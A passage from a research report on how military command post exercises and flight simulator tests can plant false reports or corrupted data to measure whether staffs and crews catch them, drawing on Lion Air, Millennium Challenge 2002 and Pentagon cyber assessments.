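In December 2018, crash investigators ran the fuller test in Boeing's engineering simulator. According to KNKT, they introduced a false angle-of-attack reading, which triggered the stick shaker and disagreement messages as well as the MCAS movements. Pilots who left the flaps extended, which kept MCAS off, had no significant trouble. With the flaps retracted, flying became harder, but the runaway-stabilizer procedure solved the problem. When the investigators recreated the accident flight, the pilots struggled to get through the unreliable-airspeed checklist and found the radio calls distracting.

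Those pilots knew what was wrong, so the session can't show how often an unprepared crew would figure it out. But it does show how to build a better test, because the investigators changed the input that had gone wrong and the simulator generated many of the consequences.

Organizers who want to plant false advice can do the same by deciding what has gone wrong inside the system, then working out which screens, messages and people the error would reach. If they only type in a bad recommendation, every other source may still be correct, which could make the error too easy to catch. They may also leave out a contradiction that the real fault would have produced, which would make the error too hard to catch.

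Some sources that seem independent will repeat the error. The first officer on Lion Air 610 asked the controller for the airplane's altitude, but the controller's display almost certainly showed the altitude transmitted by the airplane itself, so it was no more reliable than the cockpit instruments. The satellites and radars in the 1979 NORAD alert, by contrast, were independent.

The invented flight to Alder airport leaves this out, because its dispatcher always knows that the landing system is out of service. On a real flight, the dispatcher's computer might get its notices from the same faulty feed as the pilots' tablet. The dispatcher would assure the crew that Alder was fine, and a pilot who had rightly asked would become more confident in the wrong airport. If the real system works that way, the evaluator playing the dispatcher should give the same wrong answer, and the crew should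 be able to learn of the outage from the preflight papers or Alder's recorded information.

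## How a scripted events list runs a military command post exercise

In a command post exercise, a commander and staff work in their headquarters much as they would in a war, but most or all of the troops they command are imaginary. The staff read reports, make plans, brief the commander and send out orders. The commander and staff are the training audience. A separate group called exercise control runs the exercise and plays the units below the headquarters, its neighbors, its superiors and the enemy.

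Exercise control usually works from a master scenario events list (MSEL), a timed list of injects, which are the scripted events and messages given to the training audience. It may play the part of dozens of organizations over several days, while an airline evaluator plays only a few people on the radio for two pilots. Most of what the training audience learns about the invented war therefore comes from exercise control, including anything that might contradict a false report.

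### A list, a simulation or both

*A More Realistic Command Post Exercise*, by US Marine Corps majors Yates and McDonough (2006), describes two ways to run these exercises. One, which battalions and smaller units often use, relies on a scripted events list alone. A controller releases an event, such as an ambush on a supply convoy, and the commander may have to switch to another version of the plan. This method is simple, but its success depends heavily on how experienced the controllers and the list manager are.

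Larger headquarters have used computer simulations since the late 1970s. The simulation moves the units, determines which sensors can detect them and calculates losses, which controllers would otherwise settle by judgment or by rolling dice. The Marine Corps' main model in 2006 could handle up to ten sides, some of them neutral, and tracked fuel, ammunition and water. A smaller laptop program could feed its results into the staff's own command computers, so officers worked with the screens they would use in the field.

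Yates and McDonough prefer simulation for training staffs to make decisions. They argue that even experienced controllers with a meticulous events list can't make some kinds of training realistic enough. But they would still use the list for things the models of the time simulated badly, such as dealings with civilians. They also want experienced people to check that the simulated results make sense.

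The main advantage of a simulation for testing responses to false reports is that it tracks what is actually true in the exercise. Suppose a false message places enemy tanks in a village. If the staff sends a simulated drone to look, the computer will show an empty road because it has no tanks there. In an exercise that runs from a list alone, a controller has to make up what the drone sees, perhaps without knowing that a colleague's message was false. Two controllers could easily contradict each other, and the staff would then be catching unplanned mistakes.

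The best arrangement is probably to add a false inject from the events list to a running simulation. The simulation then produces much of the evidence against the inject, as Boeing's engineering simulator did once investigators fed it a false sensor reading. Without a simulation, exercise control needs a written account of what is really happening that every controller can consult.

### Fifteen months of preparation for five days of play

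US training doctrine divides a joint exercise, which involves more than one military service, into design, planning, preparation, execution and evaluation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Notice Interoperability Exercise Program* (2008) gives an unusually precise calendar for one kind of joint exercise, a simulated regional crisis. The table roughly matches that calendar to the five stages.

| Stage | Days from the start | Work |
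|---|---|---|
| Design | 450 to 360 before | A small group drafts the concept, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs approves it |
| Planning | 270 to 90 before | Three conferences set objectives, develop the scenario and finish the MSEL |
| Preparation | 45 to 2 before | Planners finish the messages that will deliver each event, then announce the exercise |
| Execution | 0 to 5 after | Exercise control releases the events and the training audience responds |
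| Evaluation | Up to 90 after | Participants hold a review, and the Joint Staff publishes a report |

The planners therefore finish the list about three months before the exercise begins. An engine failure scripted that early will still work on the day, because every flight needs its engines. But a false report meant to tempt a commander into moving the reserve, the troops held back for emergencies, tests nothing if the commander has already committed them. Under the same instruction, planners leave the staffs as much freedom of action as possible, which makes it harder to predict what they will have done by the second day.

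So someone must be able to adapt the false report during play without revealing that it is false. One way would be to write several versions in advance, each aimed at a different decision, and let the controllers choose the one that fits.

### Who writes an inject and who can change it

Specialists usually write the injects in their own field. In the no-notice program, the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate drafts the intelligence injects, and the training directorate coordinates and publishes the whole list. The intelligence directorate also supplies players and, if necessary, controllers, so a false intelligence report could be written by a colleague of the people who are supposed to catch it. The instruction restricts planning material to those who need to know, which helps, but players may still recognize a colleague's favorite trick or writing style.

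Navy ships have a similar arrangement for simulated equipment failures and damage, which sailors call casualties. According to the *Surface Force Training Manual*, training teams normally write the package of casualties and send it up the chain of command for approval. They adjust the number of casualties to the skill of the sailors on watch. This is sensible for training, but good scores from two ships may reflect tests of different difficulty.

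During a joint exercise, control groups at the Pentagon and at the main participants' headquarters release the events. A chief controller directs the exercise and, if necessary, plays the president. The controllers release events to create conditions in which the staff can achieve the agreed objectives. This purpose can conflict with measuring how often the staff makes mistakes.

Civilian emergency exercises use the same kind of list and show how the conflict arises. A handbook template from ShakeOut, an earthquake drill program, lets controllers prompt players to take certain actions, or start the actions themselves, to keep the exercise going. In *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, Riecker recommends writing spare injects in case players don't respond as the planners expected. Riecker has also improvised injects during play, and has asked chief executives to take secret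 direction from exercise control and phone the players to prod them.

These methods rescue a stalled exercise, and the participants probably learn more as a result. But suppose a staff has believed a false report and a controller playing its superior asks, "Are you sure about those tanks?" If the staff then checks and changes its mind, it will appear to have caught the error without help. Controllers need to record every prompt, and evaluators should count any correction that followed one as a miss. Controllers can even overrule what the players have done, which was the central complaint about Millennium Challenge 2002.

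### One entry in the list

Each event on an MSEL has its own entry. The *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, a blank form on the Massachusetts state government's website, has spaces for the event number, the expected and actual times, the channel, the objective, who delivers the message and who receives it. Below these, it has spaces for a description of the event, the text of the inject, the action planners expect from the players and the outcome they expect to follow.

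The form's separate spaces for the event and the inject are useful for false reports, because the planner can write what is true in the first and what the players are told in the second. But the form has no space for what other sources will show or how controllers should answer questions. Planners can usually manage without these details when an inject is true, but working them out is most of the work of planning a false one.

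The entry below, including its place names, is an example invented for this report. It uses the form's headings and adds two more, one for contrary evidence and one for replies to questions. The training audience is a brigade headquarters with one battalion in reserve.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and time | No. 47, day 2, 14:10. Controllers add the actual time |
| Objective | Check a report that could move the reserve before acting on it |
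| Sender | A controller playing the brigade's reconnaissance squadron |
| Channel | The digital message system, which also puts the report on the shared map |
| Recipient | The brigade's intelligence section |
| True situation | The system has re-sent yesterday's report with today's time. The tanks turned back yesterday |
| Inject | Thirty enemy tanks in Karsk at 13:50, heading for the Ostrel bridge, 20 km away |
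| Contrary evidence | The drone team's log shows no armored vehicles in or near Karsk from 13:40 to 14:00. The Karsk police phoned the civil affairs desk at 14:00 and mentioned that the main road was empty |
| Replies to questions | The squadron takes 15 minutes to answer, then denies sending a report today |
| Expected action | The section consults the drone log or the police, tells the commander that the report is doubtful, and asks the squadron about it |
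| Expected outcome | The reserve stays where it is. At 16:00 the enemy attacks in the south, where the brigade needs it |

The staff has reason to hurry. Tanks moving at 20 km an hour would reach the bridge at 14:50, and the reserve needs 25 minutes to get there, so it would have to leave by 14:25. That gives the staff 15 minutes after the message arrives, enough time to make two phone calls but not to wait for the squadron's answer.

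### A careful staff and a careless one

In a careful staff, an analyst opens the message at 14:12 and sees thirty tank symbols on the shared map. The analyst knows that the symbols come from the same message, so the map can't confirm it. The drone team reads out its log at 14:16. The civil affairs desk then passes on what the police had mentioned. The intelligence officer asks the squadron to confirm its report and, at 14:22, tells the commander that the tanks are probably not there. The commander leaves the reserve in place. At about 14:35 the squadron replies that it has sent no such report today.

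The careless staff also opens the message at 14:12 and looks at the map, but it takes the symbols as confirmation. The operations officer recommends moving the reserve at 14:16, the commander agrees, and the battalion leaves at 14:22 with a clear and correctly written order. By 14:30 the brigade has told its superiors about the tanks and the response. When the southern attack begins at 16:00, the reserve is at the wrong end of the brigade's area.

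An observer would have seen the careless staff share information, brief the commander, act in time and even compare two displays. But the staff mistakenly treated the map as an independent source, much as the Lion Air first officer did with the controller's altitude reading.

A third staff might leave the reserve in place only because nobody opened the message, so an observer has to record whether anyone read it. A fourth might refuse to act on the message because the commander distrusts anything that arrives through the digital system. To identify that staff, the events list should also include a true report of tanks, with equally urgent timing and a drone log that supports it.

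A headquarters has more people who could notice a false report than a cockpit does. If four people each had an independent 30 percent chance of checking it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. But the paired students in Skitka's experiment did not act independently, and these four probably wouldn't either. Each may assume that someone else has checked, and once the tanks are on the commander's map, it takes courage for a junior analyst to question them.

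A large staff also makes the sample look larger than it is. Two hundred officers may take part, but the brigade makes one decision about its reserve, so the exercise yields one result. The 2008 instruction provides for one no-notice exercise a year. If each exercise contained one false report, it would take 59 years to collect the 59 results without a miss needed to bring the upper bound on the miss rate below 5 percent. Smaller exercises at many similar headquarters would produce the evidence much sooner.

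### What observers see and what the review records

Observers usually sit or walk among the staff, take notes and compare what they see with the expected actions on the list. Event 47 would be hard to observe because its important moments happen at different desks within 15 minutes. An observer beside the commander would hear the recommendation but miss the call to the drone team. Exercise control would also need someone at the intelligence section who knew what to look for and would not visibly react when the message arrived.

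Navy researchers have built prototype tools that collect data from operators' consoles during an exercise and combine it with observers' ratings. A log of this kind could show that an analyst opened the drone record at 14:16, but not whether the analyst understood it. It also wouldn't include a question shouted across the room.

After the exercise, the participants hold an after-action review to discuss what they meant to do, what happened and what they should change. In the no-notice program, the senior Defense Department player normally hosts this review within about three days of the end. Around 90 days after the exercise, the Joint Staff publishes a report with contributions from all the participating organizations, and approved observations go into a shared collection of lessons.

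This process is good at collecting problems that people noticed, such as a radio that couldn't reach another agency, but it is less suited to false reports. A staff that never realized the tanks were imaginary would have no reason to mention them, and might blame the loss in the south on the lack of a second reserve battalion. Exercise control would have to reveal the error in the review. It should first ask people privately what they had believed and why, because once they hear the answer they may remember doubts they never had, as some of Mosier's pilots remembered signs of fire.

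The report also consists of observations, which are more useful for making recommendations than for calculating rates. A sentence such as "the staff should verify reports before acting" doesn't show how many false reports the staff received, how many it acted on, or how many true ones it rejected. Exercise control already has most of this information because the list records every planted item. It would only need to add how the staff responded to each one.

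### Responses written down in advance

The US Navy became especially interested in how teams handle information after July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

In the following decade, researchers working with Navy teams developed event-based training. Planners first decide which skills to train, then choose events that require them. For each event, experts list the acceptable responses before the exercise begins, so an observer only has to mark whether each response occurred. One version is called TARGETs, short for "targeted acceptable responses to generated events or tasks".

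In *Scenario-Based Training*, Stretton and Johnston argue that a scenario for teams has to reproduce several sources of information, rapidly changing events and time pressure. Citing earlier research, they recommend events that give a team a real opportunity to learn and that prompt the behavior the trainers want to see. Event 47 follows this advice by giving the staff a false report to check. If the list contained no false report, an observer might not see the staff check a source all week and could not fairly mark them down for it.

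As with the FAA's grade sheets, observers answer questions about specific actions, such as "Did anyone consult the drone log or the police before recommending that the reserve move?" The answer is yes or no, and two observers who saw the same events should usually agree on it.

There is clear evidence that the Navy took up the method. Its air training command gave future instructors an hour's lesson on TARGETs in a course on teaching crew coordination (CNATRA, 2004). CRESST's *Assessment of Navy Tactics* describes a related tool at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers. Students there play the tactical action officer, who directs a ship's weapons and sensors using data from many other people on watch. The evaluator and the commanding officer both enter scores for the student's response to each situation.

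The adoption of these tools suggests that instructors found them practical. It is much weaker evidence that teams trained this way do better in real operations, and no evidence that they become more skeptical of false reports. A trial that extended the approach to large joint exercises left the researchers with more questions than answers, and they wanted further work on whether the training was worth its cost.

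A list of expected responses can also be too narrow. An analyst might notice that message 47 has the same wording as one from the day before and rightly dismiss it without calling anyone. Observers using the checklist would record only that the staff consulted neither the drone log nor the police. They need space to record responses that the experts didn't think of, and someone should decide whether to accept those responses before learning which staff gave them.

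### Whether checking earns any points

Grading criteria can discourage checking even when the exercise contains a well-designed false report. Suppose an evaluator grades the staff on ten items for event 47. Four are whether the staff logs the report, maps it, passes it to operations and tells the division headquarters, each within five minutes. Another four are whether it makes a recommendation within ten minutes, orders the reserve to move, uses the right format and gets an acknowledgment. The last two are whether it checks the report and tells the commander that the report is doubtful.

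The careless staff earns eight points out of ten, which would pass under the 80 percent default that some Navy checklists use. The careful staff earns all four points for handling the report and both points for checking it. But it took 12 minutes to make a recommendation and never sent the order, so it scores 60 percent and fails.

A sensible evaluator would drop the three items about an order the careful staff was right not to send. The careful staff would then have six points out of seven, or 86 percent, and pass. But the careless staff would still have 80 percent, and someone who read only the scores would conclude both had done well. The evaluator could fix this by failing any staff that moves the reserve on an unchecked report.

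This grade sheet is invented, and real ones vary, but the published aims and standards give some reason to think that speed and completion often count for more than checking. The 2008 no-notice program was meant to exercise planning procedures, relationships between agencies, lines of command and communications. A false report that reached every headquarters quickly would meet the communications aim. CNA, a research organization that advises the Navy, found that the training assessments behind readiness figures typically depended on whether a crew had completed an event, with no objective measure of how well it performed. That finding concerns crews' training records, so it is only indirect evidence about headquarters.

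*MCRP 7-20A.2* (2023), from the Marine Corps' training command (TECOM), covers how to design exercises around a unit's essential tasks and the written standards for each. Commanders can therefore have exercises test whether staff check reports by including that check in the standard. If the standard for processing a report covers only correct formatting and a time limit, designers have little reason to plant a false report, and evaluators have nowhere to record how the staff handled one.

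Speed still deserves points, because a staff that spent half an hour checking would have lost the bridge if the tanks had been real. The fairest measure is probably whether the staff reached a justified decision in the time it had, which was 15 minutes in event 47. An evaluator can work out that limit for each inject beforehand.

### How much notice a no-notice exercise gives

Staffs usually know about a command post exercise months ahead because they have to clear their calendars, set up equipment and agree on what they want to practice, but they don't normally see the list of events. In the no-notice program, a small group plans in secret and participating commands get little or no warning. These exercises are named Eligible Receiver, followed by a number for the year.

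Even these exercises don't come as a complete surprise. Two or three days before the start, the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally send three messages: a personal one from the Chairman to senior members of the participating organizations, an administrative one explaining the arrangements, and an intelligence one giving everyone the same picture of the invented crisis. Some people know much earlier. Planners define the main participants' objectives nine months ahead, brief commanders to win their support, and tell trusted agents in the participating commands about exercises that fall late in the budget year so that they can set money aside.

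Staffs get this notice because they need to know that the crisis is invented, and because planners want to be able to tell exercise flights from real ones. The 1979 NORAD alert shows the danger of mistaking an exercise for a real attack. So "no notice" mostly means that the staff has no time to rehearse for the particular crisis, which is valuable for the same reason as the airlines' first-look tests.

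How a staff treats false reports depends more on whether it expects to be deceived than on whether it knows it is in an exercise. A warning that some reports will be wrong would put the staff on guard, but an unwarned staff may check reports less than usual, because someone has written nearly every important message in a list-driven exercise for a purpose. A report of thirty tanks heading for a bridge looks like the start of the next event, and officers who have come to practice fighting tanks will want to start the fight. The false fire message may have looked like the start of an event to Mosier's pilots too.

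Exercise control could weaken both effects by mixing the false reports with many routine messages that lead to no further events. Real headquarters receive plenty of these, but they are tedious to write, and planners with a limited number of days prefer injects that trigger events. Planners could generate many of the routine messages from a simulation or adapt them from the records of earlier exercises. The staff would then have to decide which messages mattered before asking which were true.

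## Millennium Challenge 2002 and exercises with corrupted data

In the summer of 2002, the US military ran a war game in which the opposing force sank much of the American fleet within minutes. Exercise control put most of the ships back into play and then began telling the opposing force how to fight. The attack was unscripted and came from an opponent who was free to choose his own moves. But it gave control the same problem as a planted false report that nobody catches, because one early mistake could spoil the rest of the exercise for thousands of participants.

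### A test with more than a hundred items on its list

Congress had ordered the exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, which was meant to test "rapid decisive operations", a proposed way of fighting that would finish in weeks what had taken months. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists more than 13,500 participants in 25 locations. The exercise cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with live troops, ships and aircraft.

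The American side, Blue, had a headquarters of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. The opposing side, Red, had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general (Zenko, 2015). General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, announced beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win. Zenko's history, *Millennium Challenge*, is based partly on interviews with most of the senior officials.

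Kernan told reporters afterwards that the workload included 11 major concepts, 27 joint initiatives, 46 initiatives from the individual services and 22 "war-fighting challenges" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Most of these 106 items required Blue to have a working force for three weeks.

One of the concepts, the operational net assessment, pooled intelligence from many agencies. It was supposed to show the staff how the enemy's forces, economy and politics were connected, and what each American action would lead to. People had compiled it largely by hand, so it was not AI, but it gave the staff ready-made analysis that they had orders to use. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, admitted that his organization had oversold it as a "know-all, see-all tool".

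### The attack and the warnings before it

Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an American attack was coming and struck first, with missiles and speedboats loaded with explosives. He recalled that the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

Accounts of the damage differ. Zenko gives 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, as does Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Just Security gives 16. According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), exercise control ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He wrote that control had worked backwards to that number from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". His report stayed secret until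 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it after an eleven-year review, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

Kernan blamed the simulation for much of the loss. Real ships were taking part in the amphibious landing and had to stay in narrow lanes near the coast, clear of commercial traffic. The computer moved the simulated fleet to match, so ships that would normally fight from over the horizon sat within sight of shore. Controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defense systems because they had begun firing at airliners and merchant vessels.

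According to Van Riper's report, analysts found after the attack that Blue's simulated missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare removed every hit from an air-launched missile, recalculated the damage, and found that Blue would have lost one fewer ship. That correction doesn't address Kernan's other two points, so the game is poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

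The exercise is better evidence about the staff, because the faults in the model don't explain why they failed to see the attack coming. Cash, who could watch both sides, told reporters that he had known about the strike beforehand and wondered why the staff had not. In its intelligence summary of 15 July, Blue had noted that Red appeared to be training to hit an important American ship with several kinds of weapon at nearly the same moment. On 26 July, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

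Bell, however, sensed that something was wrong. Cash explained that commanders spent hours talking to one another over the exercise's new network, and that Bell could tell from experience that the staff's recommendations did not fit. The fleet was still sunk, so his suspicion would not count as a catch in a planted-error test. But it suggests that a catch might have come from the commander, because he had other people to talk to while the staff were working inside the product they had been told to use.

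Cash warned that a gut feeling is hard to measure, and the evidence comes from one staff on one occasion. He also suggested that the staff's ordinary planning procedures may have been at fault. To separate the effect of the operational net assessment from that of the procedures, the organizers would have needed a second staff that faced the same attack without the assessment.

### From free play to a script

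Putting the ships back was only the first intervention. The main restrictions on Red came from several directions:

- **Night fighting.** Control had too few people to run the game around the clock, so Red could not start significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but a message that Van Riper reproduces, dated 29 July, allowed Blue to start ground combat and forbade Red to.
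- **Command.** From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff.
- **Air defense.** Control told Red to switch on radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and not to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in Blue's troops.
- **Chemical weapons.** Control refused Red permission to use them, first because this did not suit the character that Van Riper was playing, and later because Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise. Kernan gave reporters another reason, which was that contaminated ground would have delayed the live landings.
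- **Surrender.** Blue could not assemble enough force to attack four disputed islands, so control scripted the surrender of Red's troops on two of them.

Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. In his report he judged that the result had been "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, and that Millennium Challenge could be presented only as a training exercise.

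Kernan denied in September 2002 that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. But his own command's final report, which the public did not see for about a decade, agreed with the exercise's critic. It said that control had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", as Zenko quotes it, and conceded that the rule changes may have given Blue an advantage.

Two episodes matter more than the ships for testing how people use advice. In one, Blue hunted for Red's commander, whose position had been in the simulation since 1 August. Blue's sensors couldn't find him, so from 5 August control supplied his location every day, until a scripted raid killed him on 9 August. Someone who saw only the final result would have concluded that Blue's intelligence worked.

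The other episode was a planned raid on a terrorist group. At a review on 1 August, Bell praised it as a sign that the operational net assessment could guide a small, precise operation. According to Van Riper, Blue's staff got the information from special operations experts within exercise control, and somebody later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. Cash described what may be the same operation to reporters and credited the assessment. If Van Riper is right, the participants sincerely praised a tool for an answer that the controllers had given them. A test of an AI planning aid could go wrong in the same way if nobody logs where each piece of information came from.

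### Why the organizers needed a fleet

The organizers had strong reasons for refloating the ships. Congress had required the exercise to include live forces as well as simulation. Paratroopers, Marines and soldiers were waiting in North Carolina, in the California desert and off San Diego, and the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because they were needed for the war in Afghanistan. Zenko told Jones that about a fifth of the forces were training live and could not have done so realistically without the fleet.

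General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the organizers could let a dead force sit idle for 13 days or revive it and get 13 more days of experiment, according to the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006). Most people who have organized a large event would revive the force.

Control could have preserved the evidence by recording the attack as a defeat and noting which warnings the staff had missed, and then refloated the ships so that the landings could go ahead. The later restrictions are harder to defend if the aim was to test the new concepts, because Blue then faced an opponent whom control had instructed to lose. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, call the exercise a "poster child" for how not to run a war game. Anderson had been on the Red team.

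The three-week exercise still had some value. The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed the results from short presentations. It was impressed that a small group of specialists had quickly turned one service's headquarters into an effective joint one, and that technicians had linked more than 50 simulations. It was much less persuaded by the claims for the operational net assessment, and its members had trouble working out what it was. The board also complained that the command's presentation mixed up what had happened with people's opinions of it.

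That split is roughly what one would expect. An exercise with a scripted opponent can still show whether the computers connect or whether a new headquarters can issue orders, but not whether the staff can see through an enemy who is trying to mislead them.

### Cyber assessments during command exercises

An attack that alters a headquarters' data is closer to false advice than a missile strike is, because the screens keep working and the wrong figures look like all the others. The US military has a long-running program that could, in principle, show how staffs cope with this. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to Congress each year on its testing, most recently in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Congress has also directed the office to assess the security of working military networks during exercises, according to its fiscal year 2016 report. Many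 of these exercises belong to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region such as the Pacific or for a task such as special operations.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 drew on nearly 40 assessments with combatant commands and the services, and more than 60 tests of equipment the Pentagon was buying. The assessments continued before and during exercises in fiscal 2020, according to that year's edition.

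In its report covering 2017, DOT&E found that combatant commands usually trained in a "relatively benign cyber environment" that they were unlikely to have in a real conflict, and warned that this could give them false confidence. It raised the issue again in its fiscal 2022 report, urging that every major exercise include a "fight-through objective", meaning that participants would have to keep working under the full range of cyber attacks.

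DOT&E reported for fiscal 2023 that many commands were making the threats in their exercises more realistic. Indo-Pacific Command was leading a change from training exercises to mission rehearsals, in which a staff practices something close to its actual wartime job.

Network defenders have improved too. In another annual summary, DOT&E reported that teams playing the attackers in exercises were finding it harder to break into networks and stay there, although assessments were still exposing previously unknown weaknesses. The office estimated that the defenders were not improving faster than their likely opponents.

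These findings are about networks and the specialists who guard them. If the defenders keep the intruder out, the exercise shows nothing about the logistics officer who would have read the altered fuel figures. Nor can a catch rate be calculated from the number of assessments, 40. For that, the office would have to count how many data attacks exercise control allowed to reach the staff's screens, how many it replaced with a written notice that a system was down, and how many altered items somebody questioned before acting on them.

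Someone would also have to confirm that each item arrived. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper criticized Blue for producing almost no propaganda. After play ended, control staff told him that Blue had produced a good deal of it, but for some reason none of it had reached Red. He also listed 22 successful terrorist attacks, to which he saw only one response from Blue. He wrote that in most cases control had never worked out what the attacks would do to Blue's forces. A grader with a checklist could have marked the staff as inattentive when there had been little for them to notice.

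### The cost of an error that nobody catches

Suppose planners of a five-day exercise secretly alter a supply database to show twice as much fuel at a forward depot as there is. If the staff notice on the first afternoon, they lose an hour and learn something. If they don't, they plan an advance around fuel that does not exist, and the simulated tanks stop on the third day. People who had no chance to check the fuel figure then lose their training too. The medical unit has no casualties to practice evacuating, the air planners have no advance to support, and the allied officers who flew in to rehearse a handover go home without doing so.

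As a rough illustration, if an exercise has 15 objectives, a missed error would ruin ten of them, and the staff have a 40 percent chance of missing it, the expected loss is four objectives (0.4 × 10). In return, the planners would learn only whether one staff noticed one wrong number. A commander who has waited a year for the exercise would understandably refuse such a test.

Sometimes an exercise can't accommodate a failure that its own planners scripted. In Millennium Challenge, Red asked control to release an event from the planners' list in which terrorists shot down an aircraft carrying Blue's troops or supplies. Control refused because the schedule for moving Blue's forces was running on a computer that real operations elsewhere had left with little spare memory, and nobody could stop or change the run.

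This pressure distorts the evidence as well as reducing it. An events list might contain ten false items, five easy ones that staffs catch 90 percent of the time and five well-hidden ones that they catch 30 percent of the time. If control released all ten, the average catch rate would be 60 percent. But a prudent controller would cancel the well-hidden items first, because they are the most likely to go uncaught and derail the exercise. With only the easy items left, the published catch rate would be 90 percent, one and a half times what it should be, even though nobody had cheated.

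Much the same happens if control releases the hidden items but reveals them after an hour, before they do any damage, and the evaluators then leave them out because the staff "ran out of time". The evaluators should instead record each item as not caught within an hour.

A time limit of this kind is probably the best compromise for a large exercise. Control saves the state of the simulation, plants the error, lets the staff work for a fixed period, records what they did and then restores the saved version. Kernan pointed out that simulated forces are easy to reset, while live troops are not, so the error would have to be kept out of anything that moves real people. The staff will also learn about the error from the reset and be on guard for the rest of the week, so only the first error tests how closely they normally check.

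Planners could instead introduce the error on the last day, when most other objectives are complete. This works only until staffs learn to expect bad data that day.

### Would smaller exercises avoid the problem?

Organizers could instead run such tests outside large exercises. Twenty officers could spend a morning in a classroom with a corrupted database, and if they failed to notice the errors, the organizers would reset it and bring in the next group. The Defense Science Board recommended smaller and more frequent experiments for a similar reason, since people learn more readily from a failure when less depends on the event. Frequent small tests would also produce a usable sample sooner.

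DOT&E already does something similar. It says its Cyber Readiness Campaigns lead up to a command's main exercise with tabletop discussions, events on practice networks and other smaller sessions that examine how an attack could affect decisions.

The reply is right about cost, but a small test also removes much of what makes corrupted data hard to catch. In a full headquarters, the officer who reads the fuel figure has forty other messages waiting and assumes that the supply section has checked it. In a classroom, everyone is focused mainly on the database, and people attending a half-day session on supply data will suspect that it contains errors even without a warning.

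A small test can also remove sources that would have helped. Bell's doubts came from conversations with other commanders, and a classroom version of Millennium Challenge would probably have left those commanders out. So the bias could go either way, and organizers can't correct for it without some results from full-sized exercises for comparison.

The Defense Science Board wanted to keep large field exercises because they persuade people in a way that smaller games don't. A general who hears that 30 percent of classroom groups missed a false figure can reply that a real staff would have caught it, but Bell could not give that reply after his own fleet was defeated. He later told Zenko that the defeat had taught everyone a great lesson, and he went on to set up at least 20 red teams, groups whose job is to attack their own side's plans.

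It makes sense to use small tests to find out which kinds of error people miss and which remedies help, and then to plant a few of the same errors in large exercises, under a time limit. If the staffs catch about as many as the small groups did, organizers can rely on the cheaper small tests with more confidence.

### What a written notice can test

Exercise control can also protect the schedule by telling the staff about a problem instead of creating it. A controller hands over a card or sends a message saying that the supply system is down or that the staff's data may be corrupted. Nothing on the real network has to change, so nobody risks damaging a working system, and control can end the problem at any time by sending another message.

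| What control does | What it can test | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Announces that the supply system is down | Whether the staff can work by phone and on paper | That something is wrong, and where |
| Announces that supply data may be corrupted, but alters nothing | How the staff check their records, how long it takes, and how many correct records they throw out | That the data deserves suspicion |
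| Makes the same announcement and alters some records | How many altered records the staff find once they are looking | That the data deserves suspicion |
| Alters some records and announces nothing | Whether anyone becomes suspicious, and what they do then | Nothing, if the records look normal |

The first three are worth testing. A staff that can't function without its supply system has a serious weakness, and a notice will expose it with little effort. The second version is especially useful because it yields a false rejection rate. A staff that discards half of its good data after a vague warning does the damage an attacker would otherwise have to do.

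Control made a similar choice in Millennium Challenge when it forced Blue into a hurried raid on a threatening target. Kernan said that winning or losing mattered less than whether the commander could gather intelligence, decide and issue orders quickly. Dictating the situation did no harm for that purpose.

But an exercise that warns staffs about altered data cannot test whether they would have become suspicious on their own, just as an announced engine failure cannot test whether a pilot would have recognized it. Suppose that warned staffs find nine in ten altered records, but that only one staff in five would have become suspicious without the warning, and the rest would have used the data as it stood. The average catch rate without a warning would be about 18 percent (0.2 × 0.9), but the exercise would show 90 percent.

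A card saying that the data may be corrupted also leaves out the small oddities that real corruption tends to produce, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, a figure that hasn't changed since Tuesday, or a call from a depot asking why nobody has sent a tanker. Boeing's simulator test made the pilots' problem too simple by leaving out the extra alerts. The card makes the staff's problem simpler still, because they never have to decide whether an odd total comes from an attack or a typing error, or means nothing.

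Real headquarters receive warnings of this kind when network specialists find an intruder before the planners notice anything, so including a warning in an exercise is fair practice for those cases. But a staff that has only ever met bad data with a warning attached may come to assume that data without one is good.

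## Cadets and officers given wrong advice by a machine

In a computer experiment, a volunteer can follow a wrong recommendation without spoiling an exercise for anyone else. Researchers have recently run several such experiments with military cadets and officers, and most participants did not follow the machine when it was wrong. The airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message did far worse, but the experiments differ greatly in their tasks and in how the researchers counted errors.

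### Aircraft identification at West Point

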